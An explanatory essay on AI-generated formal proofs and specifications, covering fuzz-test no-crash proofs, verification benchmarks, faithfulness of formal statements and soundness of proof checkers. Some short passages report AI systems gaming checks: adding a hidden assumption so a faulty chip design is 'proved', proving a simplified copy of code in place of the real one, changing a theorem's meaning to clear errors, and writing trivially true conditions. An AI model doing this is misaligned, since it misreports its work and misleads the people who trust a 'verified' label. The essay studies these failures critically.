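*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) gives the example of a bug that affects one input in 10,000. A thousand random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A bug that appears only when four particular bytes have particular values affects one input in 4.3 billion, and even a billion random tests would miss it 79% of the time. Real fuzzers improve on these odds by keeping and altering inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they still try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

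Anthropic and Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems. Claude had to prove that a program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, rather than run it on many inputs. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude did this for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and that Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The approach also saves much of the work of writing specifications, because people had already written the tests and nearly every program shouldn't crash.

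A small made-up entry point in C shows what such a proof involves:

```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint8_t name[16];
  if (size == 0) return 0;
  size_t n = data[0];
  if (n > size - 1) return 0;
  for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    name[i] = data[i + 1];
  return 0;
}
```

The first byte of the input gives the length of a name, and the loop copies that many of the following bytes into `name`, which has 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. The proof has to show that each pass of the loop reads only from inside the input and writes only inside `name`. Inside the loop, i + 1 is at most n, and n is at most size − 1, so the program never reads past the end of the input.

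To show that the write is safe, the proof must establish that i < 16. The code guarantees only that i < n, and n can be as large as 255 because it comes from a single byte. The proof can't be completed because the claim is false. An 18-byte input whose first byte is 17 makes the program write to place 16, which is outside the array. Changing the code to also reject any n greater than 16 fixes this.

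After this repair the claim is true, but a prover can still fail to prove it. The proof needs a loop invariant that includes n ≤ 16, so that this fact is available on every pass of the loop. Without it, the step fails exactly as before. The checker reports an unproved claim whether the proof needs another idea or the program has a bug. One way to tell which is to look for an input that breaks the claim.

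The real proofs are much longer because they are about machine instructions rather than C, so they must track the contents of each register and memory address. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

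Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow, like the one in the example, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the developers of the Monad blockchain tried to verify critical parts of their code and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Verification can expose such bugs because a proof has to cover every case, including those that look fine and that a reviewer might skim.

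### What the proofs guarantee

Each theorem is about one test program running with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux and a processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In this model, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Users still have to trust that the model matches real processors and Linux.

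A theorem covers only the code that its entry point runs, so the rest of the library may have any number of bugs. The theorem also allows wrong answers that do no damage, so a program that misread every image file but never crashed would pass. According to OpenNET, the proofs leave out problems with threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and malfunctioning hardware.

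The size limit can matter too. Amrollahi and colleagues recall a bug in Java's binary search that survived for nearly a decade. To find the middle of a list, the program added the positions of the two ends and halved the sum. A 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so if both positions are near 1.5 billion, the sum wraps round to a negative number and the program looks for an item at a negative position. If someone proved a C version safe for all inputs under 64 MB, with one byte per item, the positions would stay below about 67 million and their sum below about 134 million, which is too small to overflow. The theorem would be true even though the bug remained for longer lists.

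Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem applies to the patched version, not to the copies people already have. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 includes only successes.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but it is a slightly unfair comparison because it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, not just that it cannot crash. The British air traffic control system iFACTS is a closer comparison. Its developers also mainly proved that the program could not crash, and they spent over 50 person-years on development and proof together. Claude proved a stronger property in at least one case. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard for the format.

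Verifying compiled code means nobody has to trust the compiler, or verify it as Leroy's team did with CompCert. But a new version of the compiler may produce different instructions, and then somebody has to redo or repair the proof.

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V, however. If Claude fixes a bug in the C source, the fix helps on every processor, but the proof does not carry over. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why the x86 processors in most PCs and servers are harder. The instruction set is more complex, and most Linux programs use a C library called glibc that contains elaborate, highly optimised code. The RISC-V proofs used a simpler library, musl. Both libraries have a function, `strcmp`, that compares two pieces of text:

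| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on one x86 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Places where the function can return | 1 | 12 |

A proof about even a very simple x86 program has to deal with the harder version of `strcmp`, because glibc calls it before the program's own code starts. During start-up, glibc on x86 tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V.

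Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started work on this in mid-September 2026, combining AI models with guidance from human experts. By the end of October they had published what they believe is the first computer-checked proof to follow an x86 program of this kind from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof is written in Lean and assumes a specific processor model, a single thread, and that requests for memory always succeed. The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It also allows for a crash during glibc's start-up, so a program that always crashed there could satisfy it. Running the program once is enough to rule that out, so testing is still useful after a proof.

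Formal proofs can also cover software that runs more than one thread. A proof from September 2026 covers xv6, a small teaching operating system, running on eight RISC-V processors at once, with interrupts and power cuts occurring in any order.

TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (November 2026) described AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind AI system that proves that compiled cryptographic code behaves as intended. This is a stronger claim than that the code doesn't crash. Cryptography suits this kind of proof because a cipher has an exact mathematical definition to compare the code with.

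### Why models scored badly on small proofs

Benchmark results from the same year are much less impressive. Verina is a set of programming tasks in Lean, each with tests and a formal specification. Amrollahi and colleagues gave 20 of these tasks to successive Claude and OpenAI models, ending with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The share of tasks for which the models wrote code that passed the tests rose to or near 100%, but the share for which they could prove that a correct program met its specification stayed below 10%, or at most one of the 20 tasks.

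The researchers then ran a larger experiment on all 189 Verina tasks and on 153 tasks from VeriBench, a harder set. Each model wrote a program from the specification. If the program passed the tests, the model had 50 attempts to prove it correct, with Lean's error messages to help, and then 50 attempts to prove it wrong.

| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
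|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model proved its program correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Program passed the tests, but the model could prove it neither right nor wrong | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Program failed the tests | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Lean rejected the program before any tests | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

Among the Verina programs that passed their tests, Opus 4.6 proved 29 of 142 correct, and GPT-5.1 proved 35 of 136. Neither model proved any program wrong. Most of the programs were probably correct, since the tasks are simple, but the models may also have missed counterexamples. The experiment therefore measures how often a model can prove its code correct, not how often incorrect code passes the tests.

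Claude proved properties of programs with 18,000 instructions only a few months after these models failed on single functions. Better models explain part of the difference, but the experiment's set-up also explains a lot. Each reply could be at most 4,096 tokens long, a few pages of text, and had to contain a whole proof. Unlike the agents in the Fermat project, the models could not build up a collection of lemmas or work on one part at a time.

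*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that Opus 4.6, working as an agent with human guidance, wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens if someone just asks a chatbot for a proof, but not to what AI can prove with time and tools.

AI needs less human guidance with proofs than it used to. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found it surprisingly good at proofs. It could complete many complex steps alone, but it needed an expert "project manager" to decide what to prove next.

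Models also fail some benchmark tasks because the benchmark itself is wrong. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks, requires a model to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification, so a model that understood the task correctly will fail if the reference is wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER using agents built on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and found that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong.

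Amrollahi and colleagues still have a good case for adding proofs to coding benchmarks. They wrote formal specifications for six bugs that developers of well-known Python projects had fixed. Each specification distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code, which the project's own tests did not do. They chose the bugs and wrote the specifications by hand, so the result shows that proofs can catch such bugs, but not how many an AI working alone would catch.

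### Old code and new code

CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, was not designed to be formally verified. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to translate its functions into Lean line by line. The agents test each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent must approve the work. The project had reached 16% of CPython by November 2026. So far, 4,071 functions have passed, and the project has 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

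One of the functions counts the numbers in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0) / 3 = 4, counting 0, 3, 6 and 9. The C code uses 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the Lean copy must do the same. If the copy used ordinary integers, the agents would be proving things about a function that never wraps around, unlike the real one.

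These theorems are about the copies, so they apply to CPython only if the copies are faithful. The evidence for that comes from tests and an AI reviewer. Claude's RISC-V proofs avoid this gap because they are about the compiled program itself, but Andrews and Zhang can prove much more about what a function does. Their project has also produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

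Anthropic and Theorem took the opposite approach and had Claude write a new interpreter for part of Python in Rust. Claude used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The proof cannot show that this description is accurate, so the team also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves up to about 850 differences, all of them known edge cases. The two projects are not a fair comparison because the new interpreter covers only part of the language, but they show several reasons why new code is easier to verify.

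To prove old code correct, somebody first has to work out what it should do. Python has a manual but no precise definition, and the manual barely covers odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. If CPython does something strange there, whoever is writing the proof must decide whether to call it a bug or write it into the specification. The author of a new program settles such questions before writing the code.

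Old code is also full of shortcuts that make it fast but hard to reason about, like the 316 instructions glibc uses to compare two pieces of text. An AI that writes new code can choose the version easiest to prove correct, and it can change the program if it can't finish a proof. To change an established library, it has to persuade the maintainers to accept a patch, and other software may depend on the old behaviour.

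New code can be very quick to verify under ideal conditions. In one 2026 experiment, an AI agent received the requirements for a program that carries out the 47 basic instructions of a RISC-V processor. It wrote the program in Rocq's own language, proved it correct against specifications that it also wrote, and converted it to C++, all within 30 minutes and without human help. The program and proof together took 1,859 lines of Rocq. Few programs would be this easy to verify, because processor manuals define each instruction exactly and the instructions are nearly independent of one another.

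Most of the software people rely on is old, and many engineers will value proof attempts on it more for the bugs they uncover than for the finished theorems. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalize one of Anthropic's software packages. After a couple of short prompts, he had 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which things happen). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, call this good news but point out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. Like Kleppmann, they find that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to the specification.

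### How AI helps with chips

Most formal tools that chip makers use work much like model checkers. An engineer supplies the circuit, written in a hardware description language, and the properties it must always have. Checking even a single component can take hours. One published check of a floating-point division circuit, the operation that was faulty in Intel's Pentium, took seven and a half hours.

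AI can propose both properties for the tool to check and invariants, which are extra facts that make a proof possible. Suppose 64 devices share a connection that only one may use at a time. The chip has a 64-bit register with one bit for each device, and a device uses the connection whenever its bit is 1 and it has data to send. At the start, only the first bit is 1. At every clock tick, each bit moves along one place, and the last moves to the front.

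The engineer wants to prove that two devices never use the connection at once. The tool tries induction, checking that the property holds at the start and that if it holds at one tick, it also holds at the next. The second check fails on a state in which two bits are 1 but neither of their devices has anything to send. The property holds at that tick, but at the next one the bits have moved to two devices that both have data, so both use the connection at once.

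The real circuit can never get into that state, because it starts with a single 1 and only moves it around. The tool doesn't rule the state out until somebody supplies the invariant that exactly one bit is 1. This invariant is true at the start, every tick preserves it, and it implies the property, so the tool can then finish the proof almost at once. The register has about 18 billion billion possible patterns, and the invariant excludes all but 64.

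An experienced engineer would see this invariant immediately, but a real design may need hundreds, many of them relating distant parts of the chip. A language model can read the design and its documentation and suggest candidates. Bad suggestions only waste time, because the tool checks each one. If the model proposes that the first bit is always 1, the tool will reject this because it fails after one tick.

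Software engineers can use AI in the same way with solver-based verifiers. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes dafny-annotator, which combines a language model with a search to add the assertions and loop invariants that Dafny needs and that most programmers have never learned to write. Dafny then checks each program with these additions, so the programmer doesn't have to trust the model to get them right.

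Engineers have to be more careful with the properties and with assumptions about what happens outside the circuit. If the AI adds the assumption that two devices never have data to send at the same time, the tool will prove that they never collide, even for a faulty circuit in which all 64 bits are always 1. An engineer who saw only the word "proved" might send that design to the factory, and the chip would fail the first time two devices had data to send at once.

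## How do we know that the formal statement says what was meant?

The proof in the chip example was valid, but the AI had added an assumption, so the proof established a different claim from the one the engineer cared about. No kernel can catch this, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement and has no access to what the person meant.

People who wrote proofs by hand had some protection against wrong statements, because somebody who expects a theorem to take six months will get suspicious if the proof takes an afternoon. Nobody gets that chance when an AI proves thousands of statements overnight. Wrong statements are also likely to be more common among proved statements than among all statements, because many of them are easier to prove. Suppose an AI translates 100 hard conjectures and accidentally makes 10 of them easy. If it then proves 3 of the 90 faithful versions and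 9 of the 10 unfaithful ones, three quarters of its checked proofs are of the wrong claim, even though 90% of its translations were right.

### Fermat's theorem with zero allowed

Buzzard gives an example of a wrong statement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. With different letters, and with a disproof added, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

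theorem fermat_is_false : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The first two lines look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem underneath substitutes these values, and the tactic `norm_num` confirms that 3 ≥ 3 and that the equation holds. Adding the conditions 0 < x and 0 < y repairs the statement. No condition on z is needed, because zⁿ can't be 0 if it equals the sum of two positive numbers.

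This mistake does little harm when someone asks an AI to prove the theorem, since a false statement has no proof. It is more dangerous when they ask the AI to settle a conjecture either way, because the AI could return a checked disproof of the misstated version. By contrast, the version of Fermat's theorem discussed earlier, in which x, y and z must satisfy the equation for every n at once, is weaker than the real theorem, so it can be proved and the mistake stays hidden.

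### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Program specifications often go wrong by being too weak. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use the sorting example from earlier, in which the specification requires only that the output is in increasing order. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
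{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition, written after `ensures`, requires each item in the output `b` to be no larger than the items after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items to compare, so the postcondition holds and Dafny verifies the program.

The missing condition is one more line:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which items a list contains and how many times, but not their order. Dafny now rejects the program, because an empty list does not have the same items as a list that isn't empty. It may be tempting to add something simpler, such as a condition on the length, but this would still let wrong answers through. For the input [3, 1, 3], these are the outputs that four different specifications allow:

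| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same length, every item from the input | In order, same multiset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| [0, 0, 0] | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 1, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| [1, 3, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last specification allows exactly one output for any given list of whole numbers. But if the program sorts people by age, two people of the same age can still come out in either order, and somebody has to decide whether that matters.

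Amster and colleagues also give a subtler example, in which a method should remove the first element of an array. Given [7, 8, 9], it should return [8, 9], but because of one wrong index, the specification requires [7, 8]. This is one of 182 Dafny examples with a deliberate mismatch between the specification and the written requirement, and Dafny verifies all of them.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers about 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promised Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, reports a warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

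Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published whatever it had before some of the formalizations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. The catalogue puts a "Lean" badge on every group of papers that has a formalization, so a hurried reader could easily think that Lean has checked the main result.

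OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day later. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that formalized papers are more reliable. More than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so a single error in a random paper would probably have been in one of those anyway.

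A correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof it was based on is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

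Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. These mismatches do not cast doubt on the main theorem, which Lean has checked, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger lemma has to rely on the paper's proof of it, which Lean has not checked.

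They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This worst-case result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but gives little indication of how often AI will mistranslate an ordinary theorem.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

A reader who knows Lean can check the formal statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib does not have yet, and the reader has to check those definitions too.

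A finite group is a finite collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to give a third and each can be undone. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", and 26 "sporadic" groups that don't fit into any family. The original proof that this list is complete fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, had formalized the classification in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

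The final statement is a few lines long, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these lines hold the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. At 100 lines an hour, which is only a guess, a specialist would need 56 hours to read the 5,600 lines.

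Buzzard thinks that "by far the strongest evidence" for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. A mistake in the statement can make it false, and then nobody can prove it. For example, the claim that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7 becomes false if somebody types 8 instead of 7, because the list then omits the prime 7. Similarly, if Axiom's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the classification's list, and the theorem would be false unless another entry happened to cover it.

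However, if somebody adds 9 to the list of primes, the claim is still true and the proof still works. The classification would also remain true if its list included an extra group that does not belong there. If the definition of a family were so broad that it covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. That seems unlikely here. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* reports that the proof follows the route of the original one, and the agents would probably have found a much shorter proof if the theorem were trivial. But one superfluous group would hardly have changed the work. The proof is therefore strong evidence that nothing is missing from the list, but much weaker evidence that every group on it belongs there.

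Other people can test the definitions directly. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, separately constructed 15 of the sporadic groups and proved how many elements each has and that each is simple. If somebody proved that Axiom's definitions of these 15 give the same groups as Höhn's, a mistake in any of them would have to be in both versions. This comparison would not cover the other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster.

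An open conjecture has no proof to test the definitions in its formal statement, so people must find any mistakes by other means. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If people miss a mistake in that code and an AI later proves the statement, it may have proved something much easier than the Hodge conjecture.

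### Programs and their models

A proof about software can also fail because it is about a mathematical model that differs from the real program. This short Python program adds 0.1 until the total is 1:

```
total = 0
while total != 1:
    total = total + 0.1
```

A loop might add 0.1 to a total, starting from 0, until the total equals exactly 1. In a model that uses real numbers, the loop stops after ten passes, and a proof assistant will accept a proof of this. But a computer stores 0.1 as a binary fraction that is slightly off, so after ten passes the total is 0.9999999999999999. The next pass takes it beyond 1, and the program runs for ever. An AI can also create a mismatch between the model and the program if it finds the code too complicated, writes a simpler version and proves that correct instead. The proof then doesn't cover any bugs in the complicated parts. This is why the CPython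 project described earlier tests its Lean copies against the real Python.

Another danger is a vacuous theorem, one whose assumptions can never all be true. Suppose a valve must open whenever the pressure is between 100 and 1,000 kilopascals. One engineer enters the minimum as 100 kilopascals, and another enters the maximum as 10 bar, which is the same as 1,000 kilopascals but goes into the theorem as the number 10:

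```
theorem valve_opens (pressure : Nat) (valveOpen : Bool)
    (h1 : 100 ≤ pressure) (h2 : pressure ≤ 10) :
    valveOpen = true := by
  omega
```

No number is at least 100 and at most 10, so the two assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so `omega` completes the proof without using any information about the valve, and the theorem would hold even if the valve never opened. Asking for an example, in this case a pressure that satisfies both assumptions, exposes the problem. In larger projects, the conflicting assumptions may be in different files, and nobody will notice the conflict by reading only one of them.

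*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three things that a claim of "verified" code may conflate: the verifier accepts the program, the proof refers to a specification that came from outside the model, and the specification means what the user wanted. The first can be true without the other two. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, had three language models write the conditions to prove for 355 C programs. The median success rate was 100% for every model, but some of the conditions were trivially true and did nothing to show that the programs worked. On average, the verifier could prove conditions from simple rule-based tools more reliably, though these tools covered only basic safety.

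### Testing a statement

If a trusted library already contains the statement, the best check is to compare the new version with the library's. Anthropic could do this for Fermat's theorem, and the tool comparator automates the comparison. A new theorem won't be in any library, but its author can build the statement from Mathlib's definitions as far as possible, so that readers have fewer new lines to check.

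Another check is to prove simple consequences. For the earlier definition of even numbers, one would prove that 4 is even and that 3 is not. The second proof would fail if the definition allowed fractions. Trying small numbers immediately exposes the problem with the wrong Fermat statement. A statement that should be hard to prove but turns out to be easy is also suspicious. *P³* (2026), which presents a set of programming tasks in Lean, uses an AI reviewer to flag specifications that a trivial tactic can prove or that do not depend on the program.

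One can also test a software specification on deliberately broken programs, called mutants. A tool makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤, and checks whether the specification rejects the result. Suppose the change makes a sorting program drop repeated items, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. A specification that requires only sorted output accepts this, so it is too weak. The version with the multiset condition rejects it. *KBSpec* (2026) scores Java specifications by how many mutants they reject, and *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) does much the same with faults in chip designs. When a faulty design passes, the AI receives the fault and must strengthen its properties. In the better cases, the final properties caught 90–100% of the valid faults.

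Mutants can only show that a specification fails to exclude particular mistakes. If both the program and its specification ignore a requirement, such as keeping passwords out of a log file, small changes to the program will probably never reveal the omission. Tests from someone who had no part in writing the specification may help. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models on 11 problems. The best model wrote programs that Dafny verified for 10 of them, and the second best for 9. Since a program could pass because its specification was weak, they also ran the programs on difficult inputs collected by competitive programmers.

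*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to measure how well AI writes specifications. Six models each wrote a Rocq specification for each of 164 short programming tasks. Each specification had to accept the correct outputs (about 750 per task on average) and reject ten wrong outputs produced by mutants. One task is to sort only every third item of a list. A good specification requires that those items are in order, that all the others stay where they were, and that the output has the same items as the input.

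The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 tasks, or 28%. This score mostly measures how well the AI could write proofs. To show that a specification accepted an output, the AI had to prove it in Rocq, and these proofs often failed. When the researchers put specifications written and reviewed by human experts through the first half of the test, with the same AI writing the proofs, only 50 of the 164 passed. Every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed the second half, which used wrong outputs. The tasks were simple and left little room for a weak specification, but the test was also lenient, because the AI did not have to prove its judgment that a specification rejected an output.

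*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) uses 500 harder tasks from programming contests and 1,403 programs, some correct and some incorrect. A good specification should let a verifier distinguish the correct programs from the incorrect ones.

### Independent restatement

A model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards reading the formal text as a specification of sorting, and may overlook that something is missing. Amster and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing the work between two models. One translates the formal text into English without being given the requirement. The second compares this translation with the requirement, but is not given the formal text. This method is a stricter version of Szegedy's idea of translating back into English.

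They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. In about 1,000 of these they had rewritten the formal text without changing its meaning, so that a model could not score well just by noticing that somebody had edited it. The table gives the average of two rates, the share of faithful texts that the method accepted and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejected:

| Language | One model compares both | The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | Independent restatement |
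|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the restatement method used the same list. Letting the second model also read the formal text made the results 1.4 to 4.5 points worse. With stronger models as the judge, in a variant that included the formal text, the advantage shrank to almost nothing, so the method may matter less as models improve.

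In Lean, the method caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly rejected about 13% of the faithful ones. Suppose a textbook project has 1,000 statements, and 50 are wrong. The method would flag about 44 of these along with 120 good ones, so a person would have to read about 164 statements instead of 1,000. It would miss about six wrong ones. It could miss more in practice, because the unfaithful examples in the test came from artificial changes, such as negating a theorem or altering a number, and a natural misunderstanding may be harder to spot.

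One can also translate the statement twice, separately, and try to prove that the two translations are equivalent. The kernel checks that proof, so nobody has to trust an AI judge. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tried this on 183 pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted, and found proofs for 113. The other 70 remained unsettled, because a failed search does not show that two statements differ. But an equivalence proof doesn't help if both translations contain the same misunderstanding.

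### How often AI gets the statement right

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well AI translates theorems. They took 227 statements from university textbooks and counted a translation as correct if Lean could process it and two AI judges considered it faithful. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but correct translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers agreed with most of the judges' rejections and confirmed that the agent had produced valid Lean with the wrong meaning for at least 23.8% of all the statements. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce valid code for more statements, but the judges rejected nearly half of these additional translations. The agent had presumably removed some errors by changing the theorem's meaning.

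Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 valid translations by the two models, but a closer AI review found real errors in only 4 of them. Some of the accepted translations are probably wrong too. In audits of weaker systems, people disagreed with about 4% of the acceptances. If the same was true here, the two models made around 20 mistakes in 454 translations, or about 4%. By comparison, 18 of the 227 originals (8%) were false as printed or missing some context.

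The audit mentioned earlier found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful, a figure that may therefore be too low for the latest models on textbook material. Research papers are harder. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark from theoretical computer science, experts reviewed formal statements and proofs that AI had drafted from recent papers. They had to revise 31% of the theorem statements but 15% of the proofs, although a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The experts had to find the unfaithful statements themselves because Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the statement says what was meant.

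## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

A faulty proof checker could accept an invalid proof even if the formal statement means what its author intended. This happened in July 2026, when Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers.

A soundness bug is a defect that lets a proof checker accept a false statement, and one can be enough to defeat the checker completely. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving `False`, which in Lean is a proposition that should have no proof. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can then prove any other claim.

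### What has to be right

The trusted base of a checked theorem has five layers: the logic on paper, the kernel's code, the axioms, the surrounding software and the hardware.

If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, even a perfect kernel would accept false theorems. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall an earlier result that this logic is consistent if and only if a certain extension of ordinary set theory is. The extension assumes infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino show that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, a class of statements that includes Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture. Readers can't test the logic's consistency by running a program, so they have to decide whether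 they believe the set theory, in which nobody has found a contradiction after about a century of study.

The kernel is a program (Lean's is written in C++), and its programmers can make mistakes unrelated to the logic. Few readers could audit the code, but readers can export a proof and run it through a checker that someone else wrote.

Authors can also add axioms of their own, as in this example:

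```
axiom shortcut : 1 = 2

theorem bad_sum : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd shortcut (by decide)

#print axioms bad_sum
```

The first line declares that 1 = 2. Lean can prove that 1 ≠ 2, so the theorem follows from the contradiction, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The last line makes Lean report that `bad_sum` depends on `shortcut`, which is not one of Lean's three standard axioms. An unfinished step would also appear in this report. The test works unless the file was written to deceive. Such a file can run code that changes what Lean displays, so it is safer to read the axioms from an exported copy of the proof.

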